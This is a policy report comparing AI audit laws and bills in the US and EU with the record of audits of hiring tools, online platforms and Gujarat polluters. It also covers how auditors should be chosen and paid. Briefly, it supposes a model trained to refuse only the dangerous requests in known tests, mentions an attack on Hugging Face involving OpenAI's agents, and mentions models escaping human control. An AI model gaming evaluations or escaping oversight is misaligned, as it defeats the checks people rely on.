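The FRONTIER Act would create two levels of outside scrutiny. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, with a report at least every six months.

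The bill would also correct several weaknesses in the Illinois law. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could not protect themselves with empty promises. Auditors and IVOs would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. Each IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could see the unredacted version and review redactions that looked excessive.

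Judging whether safeguards are good enough would be much harder than checking compliance. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and thinks it might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion:

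- With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes.
- With a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is $100 billion, and it fails.

Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, as Cotra's warning about the immature science of these risks implies. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill would require each IVO to submit its methods for approval before receiving a licence, which would at least let the government reject the worst methods.

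Another flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold to account for factors such as more efficient training, but could not lower it. More efficient training lets developers build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, and this ban would have no expiry date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) reports that the sponsors had narrowed the ban after critics called their earlier version too broad.

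The federal bill would replace several state laws with one national rule, and the largest developers would face a tougher audit than Illinois requires. But some companies that could need an audit under the Illinois law would no longer have to be audited. For example, the federal bill would not require an audit of a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development over three years, and Illinois could no longer require one itself.

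### California tries again

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would add outside oversight to SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outsiders in voluntarily, but under AB 1 developers would not choose the evaluators. Because the threshold depends on spending, the bill would also cover a start-up with no revenue if it spent enough.

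The bill would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. An annual audit might find a dangerous internal model months after staff began using it, while an evaluator inside the company could report it much sooner. Bauer-Kahan also argues that SB 53 left it unclear whether developers had to report recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, so the public has depended on what companies chose to reveal.

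AB 1 still has to pass both houses of the legislature and get the governor's signature. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supports it. However, Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals if adopted as written. The FRONTIER Act would also be an obstacle, because its limits on state law specifically cover outside audits.

State senator Josh Becker introduced a companion bill, SB 27, on the same day. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. These figures are well suited to an audit because an auditor can check them against computer records. Virginia's SB 384 is more cautious and only requires officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work.

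### None of them requires interpretable frontier models

As far as their published terms show, a developer could comply with all of these laws and bills without being able to explain how its model works. The Great American AI Act draft mentions interpretability only as a subject for voluntary guidelines and research prizes. The FRONTIER Act does not require interpretability, and Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 lists no such requirement. The EU requires vendors to help deployers interpret a system's output, but that duty does not require vendors to be able to explain how the model works.

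Illinois could still indirectly require some interpretability work. If a developer promises in its framework to examine a model's internal activity before release, it must keep that promise, and from 2028 an auditor will check whether it did. A developer can avoid this duty by leaving the promise out. The FRONTIER Act could prevent this if the Commerce Department included reports on such work in its minimum requirements for frameworks.

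| Measure | Status on 7 December 2026 | Outside check | Does the outsider judge whether safeguards are good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | No, only whether the developer met its duties and followed its framework |
| **California SB 53** | Law, in force | None required | No |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Law, effective January 2027 | None required | No |
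| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Law, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Notified bodies for some biometric systems and regulated products | Yes, against the Act's requirements |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Law, in force, with a voluntary code | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Partly, by testing models for systemic risks |
| **Great American AI Act** | Discussion draft | Licensed IVO | Yes |
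| **FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)** | Bill in committee | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed IVO for very large developers | Yes, for very large developers |
| **California AB 1** | Newly introduced bill | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the developer | Probably, since Bauer-Kahan wants independent evaluation from development to deployment |

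## How have compulsory audits worked so far?

The Illinois audits of frontier developers are more than a year away, but there is already evidence from two older mandates. New York City has enforced bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but few of the employers that researchers checked had posted one. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Almost every platform published its audit, but the auditors often avoided the hardest questions.

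### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 complies by posting the figure, though it might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

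The city's 2023 rules narrowed the law considerably. It now covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 therefore needs an audit. Another employer using the same software could show recruiters the score alongside the application, tell them to weigh everything equally, and decide that the law doesn't apply, even if busy recruiters follow the score almost every time. That employer doesn't have to tell anyone about its decision.

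The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't settle how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can exclude data from certain periods if it discloses this. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which may hide how the tool treats small minorities. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems their audit firm met when it tried to automate these audits.

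For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates:

- Audit reports: 18 ÷ 391 ≈ 4.6%
- Notices: 13 ÷ 391 ≈ 3.3%

The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider can't tell why an employer has not posted an audit. The employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law.

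Nearly all the posted audits reported favorable impact ratios, above 0.80. These audits may not be typical, because an employer that received a bad result had a strong incentive to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. The posted audits are therefore weak evidence about the fairness of hiring software in general.

A December 2025 report by New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one possible breach,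 while the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 that it had missed.

Relying on complaints works badly when the people affected don't know about the breach. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department struggled to identify breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A candidate who receives no notice doesn't know that software scored her, so an employer that ignores the whole law is less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a poor audit.

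The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, a briefing by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the enforcement gaps as one of three developments employers should know about.

Regulators of frontier AI should find it easier to identify which companies must be audited. Only a few companies train models large enough to be covered, whereas thousands of New York employers may be using software that outsiders can't see. But a developer near a legal threshold could still decide that it falls below. A law could require any company that might be covered to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Filing neither would then be a breach, and the regulator could act without waiting for a complaint.

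### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The DSA's audit duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it meets the Act's duties, which range from answering complaints about illegal content to assessing "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists three possible audit opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a timetable. The platform sends the report to the European Commission and publishes a version without confidential material.

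All 19 services in the first round published their reports, which makes the DSA's publication rule far more effective than New York's. The Commission decides which services are covered and publishes the list, so a missing report is easy to notice. Two platforms designated in 2024, Temu and XNXX, had not published any reports by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

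Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, as Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, compared the results of the first two rounds:

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Services with a negative overall opinion** | 84% | 83% (19 of 23) |
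| **Individual duties rated positive** | 72% | 79% |
| **Individual duties rated positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Individual duties rated negative** | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look very bad mainly because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. The ratings of individual duties are more informative, and they suggest that platforms improved. For example, negative ratings for the public advertisement archives that platforms must keep fell from roughly 63% to 19%. But the three percentages for individual duties add up to 100, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor declines to rate a duty that would have failed, the figures improve even though the platform has changed nothing.

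Auditors often declined to give an opinion. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their main risk duties because the Commission was already investigating them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that EY left unrated for Facebook and six that KPMG left unrated for TikTok. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for 17% to 18% of services. They also treated similar situations differently. They gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of investigations, but gave X a negative opinion for the same reason, although none of its individual ratings was negative.

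An industry group to which the large accounting firms belong had advised them to withhold an opinion in many such cases. It argued that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. This argument has some merit, since an auditor who issues a confident opinion and is then contradicted by the regulator may face legal trouble. The DSA also allows for cases in which an auditor can't reach an opinion, provided the report explains why. But an investigation is also a reason to examine a duty more closely, and Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that explicitly lets auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation. EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI Consulting rated X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them, so such an assessment was evidently possible.

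### What the European auditors tested

To check whether a platform suspends people who "frequently" post illegal content, an auditor must decide how often "frequently" is. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it used Meta's own definitions when it audited Facebook. Meta's threshold for "frequently" was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient and wants auditors to interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, as lower courts do.

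In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) puts more of the blame on the Commission's rules. Auditors must give "reasonable assurance", which means positively confirming that information is materially correct, but the rules supply no benchmarks for doing so. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* shows the effects by comparing how auditors of eight platforms handled one rule on disclosing paid promotions. The auditors seemed to understand the rule differently, and some tested compliance more rigorously than others, yet all eight platforms passed.

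Auditors were much tougher when a duty was specific. In the second round, 43% of ratings were negative for the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Only 5% to 9% were negative for the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. The auditors rarely asked whether a platform had reached the right conclusion about a risk.

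Zornetta reports that first-round auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures, including gaps and inconsistent figures. Without an outside check, readers would have had little reason to doubt those figures.

The DSA audits showed little sign of hands-on testing. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram let people choose such a feed but did not save the choice. EY's reports did not mention this as a problem, although an auditor might have noticed it by using the apps for a few days. In its YouTube audit, EY said it expressed no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. An audit of an AI developer with the same exclusion would not cover its models.

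FTI Consulting's audit of X was the most critical of the first round, and the only one with negative ratings on risk duties. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but never produced the assessment. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might eventually disagree with them. It also hired a different auditor, BDO, which followed the industry advice and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

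Even FTI missed an important breach when it found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and the Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) lists researcher access among the breaches.

Platforms can also reject an auditor's advice if they give reasons. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument but could not force Pornhub to change.

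### Did regulators use the audits?

There is little public sign that audit findings have informed how EU regulators supervise companies, although the EU's detailed audit rules, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, say they can "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision". In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. The Commission had commissioned an independent organisation to make test purchases on the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) also cites Temu's own risk reports, its answers to official questions, information from third parties and customs data, but no audit. Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, which makes the omission less surprising.

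AliExpress is a better test because KPMG had audited it. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company for failing to assess and reduce risks, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). KPMG had given no opinion on those duties in the first round. On 3 December the Commission accused Meta of doing too little about fraudulent advertisements, citing outside evidence, Meta's replies and complaints from national regulators. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't mention an audit either.

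Audits may have helped investigators decide where to look without being mentioned in press releases. Outsiders can't rule this out because the Commission generally keeps its evidence confidential, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* explains. Still, the Commission learned something about Temu from test purchases that it could not have learned by reviewing the company's written procedures.

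The DSA's strictest duties will soon apply to OpenAI, a leading AI developer. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations. These include the yearly audit, so OpenAI may have a compulsory audit in Europe before it has one in Illinois. The European audit will cover matters such as illegal content and children's safety, but it will probably reveal little about stolen weights or the risks of models that only OpenAI's staff use.

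Illinois could easily repeat the DSA's problems with standards, since its auditors will judge each developer against its own framework, much as EY judged Facebook against Facebook's definitions. Legislators could set minimum requirements for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would. They could also state that auditors may not withhold an opinion just because an investigation is open, and protect auditors from liability for reasonable conclusions that the regulator later rejects.

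### The charge of audit-washing

"Audit-washing" can mean the false reassurance that worried Ezra Klein, but it can also mean that legislators settle for audits instead of passing a ban or a stronger rule. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) warned that governments were quickly building their rules around audits despite unresolved concerns about them. The institute's Sarah Myers West objected that relying on audits leaves under-resourced outsiders to police companies worth billions, and she called audits "a fairly weak foundation" in a remark the institute quoted.

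Audits under New York's law can easily give false reassurance. An employer can post a ratio of 0.90, and a candidate may conclude that the tool is fair, even though the ratio leaves out a lot. In Europe, FTI's decision to pass X on researcher access would have misled readers, but it did not stop the Commission from fining X. The danger would be greater under a law that let companies use a clean audit as a defence in court.

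It is much harder to show that audits displace stronger rules, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them. Illinois is at least one counterexample. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, as the Washington Legal Foundation notes, and the state went on to require audits of frontier developers six months later. Unlike Local Law 144, the Illinois law prohibits the discrimination itself, and it applies whether or not an employer has had an audit. A rejected candidate would still need evidence, which a good audit could supply.

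### Outside audits that changed products

The best evidence that audits can improve products comes from work that no law required. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They compared error rates by gender and skin type, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, for whom the error rate was below 1%.

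Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the companies had released new versions. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered:

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% |
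| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% |
| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved greatly, and all of them did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had left out. The audit may not have caused all of the improvement, because the technology was advancing quickly and there are no earlier figures to show whether Amazon and Kairos had been improving too. But the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and general technical progress doesn't explain that as well.

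Amazon and Microsoft may have fixed only what researchers measured. *Saving Face* (2020) tested their software on several tasks and found the smallest gaps between demographic groups in gender classification, the task on which both had already faced a public audit. A frontier developer might similarly train its model to refuse the dangerous requests in a well-known test but not others. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some of their tests secret and changing them every year.

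Making the software more accurate also doesn't address objections to face analysis itself, since better recognition of darker-skinned faces could make it more useful for surveillance. Sometimes, though, an audit leads a company to remove a feature. Twitter used an algorithm to decide which part of a photograph to show in a preview. After outside researchers and the company's own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces, Twitter stopped using it for most images, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

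*Gender Shades* chose the products and the test, needed nobody's permission to publish, and named the companies. The follow-up showed the public which companies had improved. New York and the EU instead let the company being audited hire the auditor, and EY even used Facebook's own definitions. A regulator could follow *Gender Shades* more closely by setting the test itself and publishing every company's results side by side each year.

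## Who should choose, pay and supervise auditors?

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, as X did after FTI Consulting's critical report, and the auditor knows this before starting work. Suppose a small audit firm's only clients are four AI developers, each paying $1 million a year. If a harsh report drives one of them away, the firm loses a quarter of its income, while a lenient report loses it nothing unless somebody later discovers the fault. The auditor can keep the client happy without lying, by accepting the client's reading of a vague duty or skipping a test that might go badly.

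Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds often pay for the ratings. Researchers compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites this comparison and reports its own experiment on changing how auditors get their work and their pay.

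### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. The state's High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A plant had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, took measurements and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that legislators might now propose for AI audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

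These safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants under this system said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. So many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random to keep the old system. For the other half, they changed four things:

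- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from local colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for small airborne particles. Most of their readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The engineers found that 59% of the plants were over it.

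Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 28.8% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23.4 percentage points:

- False reports remaining: 28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4%
- Reduction: 23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The new system had therefore not simply attracted more honest auditors.

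About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator seldom used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, against small violations.

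The researchers estimated the extra cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but called both figures tentative. Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015 in response to the findings, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

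### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a public fund, and the fund could pay auditors the same fee whatever they found. The fee has to cover the cost of honest testing, because otherwise auditors have a reason to skip tests.

Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, and some specialise, so a lottery might send experts in biological weapons to investigate a developer's computer security. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first get to know a client's books, and the same would make sense for a developer's models and internal systems.

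Back-checks work only for questions that have a right answer. A second team could rerun some of the auditor's tests on the same version of a model, or confirm from computer logs that the developer ran a test it described. But no measurement can show that an auditor was wrong to call the risk of catastrophe "low". If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second team on such judgments, the auditors would have a reason to guess what that team would say. The regulator could instead pay them based on how well they do in blind tests with planted faults.

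The trial is a better guide to auditing hiring tools because others can check an impact ratio, as they can a pollution reading, and a regulator could sample audits from a city's many employers. The ethics community could therefore borrow most of the Gujarat system, but the safety community would have to adapt it.

Neither could safely expect the same result from adopting just one part. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

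The new system also didn't reduce the share of plants that filed no audit, which was roughly three in ten each year under both systems. Some of these plants said the rule didn't apply to them, much as New York employers can decide that their hiring software falls outside the city's law.

### Four ways to appoint an auditor

| Who decides | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The company, freely** | Illinois's audits of AI developers from 2028 | The company shops for a lenient auditor |
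| **The company, from a licensed list** | Gujarat's old system | Licensed auditors compete to be lenient, or the industry influences the licensing body |
| **The state assigns a private auditor** | Gujarat's new system | Too few auditors are suitable, or officials assign weak ones |
| **The state inspects directly** | Gujarat's own pollution inspections | The state has too few skilled staff |

When a company can choose any auditor, the law usually tries to protect the auditor's independence with rules on financial ties, as Illinois does. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who owns no shares in a client can still want to be hired again next year.

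Licensing keeps out people who can't do the work, but it doesn't change qualified auditors' incentive to be lenient. Every auditor in Gujarat's failed system was certified. Licensing would help more if the licensing body regularly repeated auditors' work and withdrew licences from those who got it wrong. Gujarat's regulator could withdraw certificates, but it distrusted the audits so much that it hardly reviewed them. A licensing body can also come under the industry's influence, known as capture, especially if it depends on companies for expertise.

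If the state assigns auditors, companies can't shop for a lenient one, but they will want to influence the officials who make the assignments. A government that wanted a national AI champion to succeed could also assign it a lenient auditor. Choosing auditors by lot prevents this if the pool is large enough. Even then, the people doing the back-checks could start to collude with the auditors, which Duflo and colleagues saw as a long-term risk in Gujarat.

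Regulators can also inspect plants themselves, without private auditors. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not watch them all closely. The same researchers also tested more frequent inspections. A summary of the results in the grant database Grantome describes a modest improvement at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. Nearly one in five approved posts at India's central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

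A frontier AI inspectorate would have only a handful of companies to visit, but it would have difficulty hiring experts because those companies could pay them far more. A government could get by with fewer experts if it used them for back-checks and assigned the routine audits to private auditors. That combination looks the most promising for frontier developers, since it stops companies from choosing their own auditors without requiring the state to do every audit itself.

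### California's two laws on auditors

California's approach is closer to a licensed list of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs) and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

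The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and measurements they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest, and whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

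A company may pay the IVO that assesses it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It can also choose which IVO to hire, or hire none. Gujarat's old system also let companies choose and pay their auditors, and those two features did most to encourage auditor shopping.

Under the first version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Given the Gujarat results, it would have been risky to let companies buy this protection from certifiers they had chosen. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a judge or jury can consider how good the audit was.

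A later version would have created a state commission to write audit standards. An analysis for the California Assembly describes two sets, one for minimum legal compliance and another for safety practices that go well beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor these standards. It requires the agency to convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify suitable standards. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but the law does not guarantee them membership in the groups, so the ethics community has a weaker position than the safety community or the industry.

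AB 1405 applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably have to register, even if the audit were voluntary.

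To register, an auditor must list its certifications, the California laws it audits against and the standards it uses. It must also explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state will publish this information, which clients can then check, along with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also sets rules on independence. A registered auditor cannot:

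- accept an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence,
- audit a system or process that it helped to design or run,
- assign someone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit as the client's employee during the previous 12 months, or
- let the people doing the audit seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.

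Reasonable pay from the client does not by itself count as an interest that impairs independence. The final law also has a weaker rule on jobs than an earlier draft, which would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. Under the final law, an auditor could apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, which gives auditors who want such a job a reason to please the client.

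AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the client a signed report that sets out the results, the evidence and what the auditor could not examine. It does not require anyone to send this report to the state or publish it. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, so officials investigating a complaint may be able to see them later. Anyone can report misconduct through the state's website, and an audit firm may not punish an employee who does. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

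The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accounting firms follow two sets of rules. But the profession's standards did not stop large accounting firms from avoiding the hardest questions when they audited Europe's platforms.

Running the register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover even the lower figure, each would pay:

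$5 million ÷ 20 = $250,000

A large accounting firm could afford the fees more easily than a small non-profit. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so legislators could protect small auditors by funding part of the cost.

### Virginia studies the idea

As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have let a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The version that became law instead directed a legislative commission to study whether an IVO system would be practical. Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model, announced that the measure had passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.

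The law, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the commission to consider whether anyone can measure the risks that IVOs would assess, how well existing methods work and what the system would cost. If the commission favours IVOs, it must also consider whether a state agency could license them. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for the work, which might pay for some expert advice but not for a trial like Gujarat's.

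The campaign group Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, it presents the Virginia, California and Illinois laws as steps towards an audit system like the one for company accounts.

### What can accounting teach?

The Transparency Coalition points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on their clients' figures. Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and its collapse came after the damage was done. Similarly, the collapse of an AI auditor wouldn't help people who had already been killed by a danger it missed.

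Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for Arnold and Toner's proposed supervisor of AI auditors. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. An AI version could repeat some of the auditors' tests, compare how audit firms handled similar developers, and bar any firm that ignored obvious problems. It would do much more than California's register, which depends largely on complaints.

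The 2002 reform still left companies to hire and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. When Duflo and colleagues published their trial in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. AI audit laws modeled on accounting would have the same weakness, because AI companies would hire and pay their own auditors.

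The comparison with financial auditing is useful on access, because accountants already see confidential records without publishing them. It is less useful on evidence, because an accountant can check a company's cash balance against the bank's records, but no comparable record exists for checking how likely a model is to escape human control.

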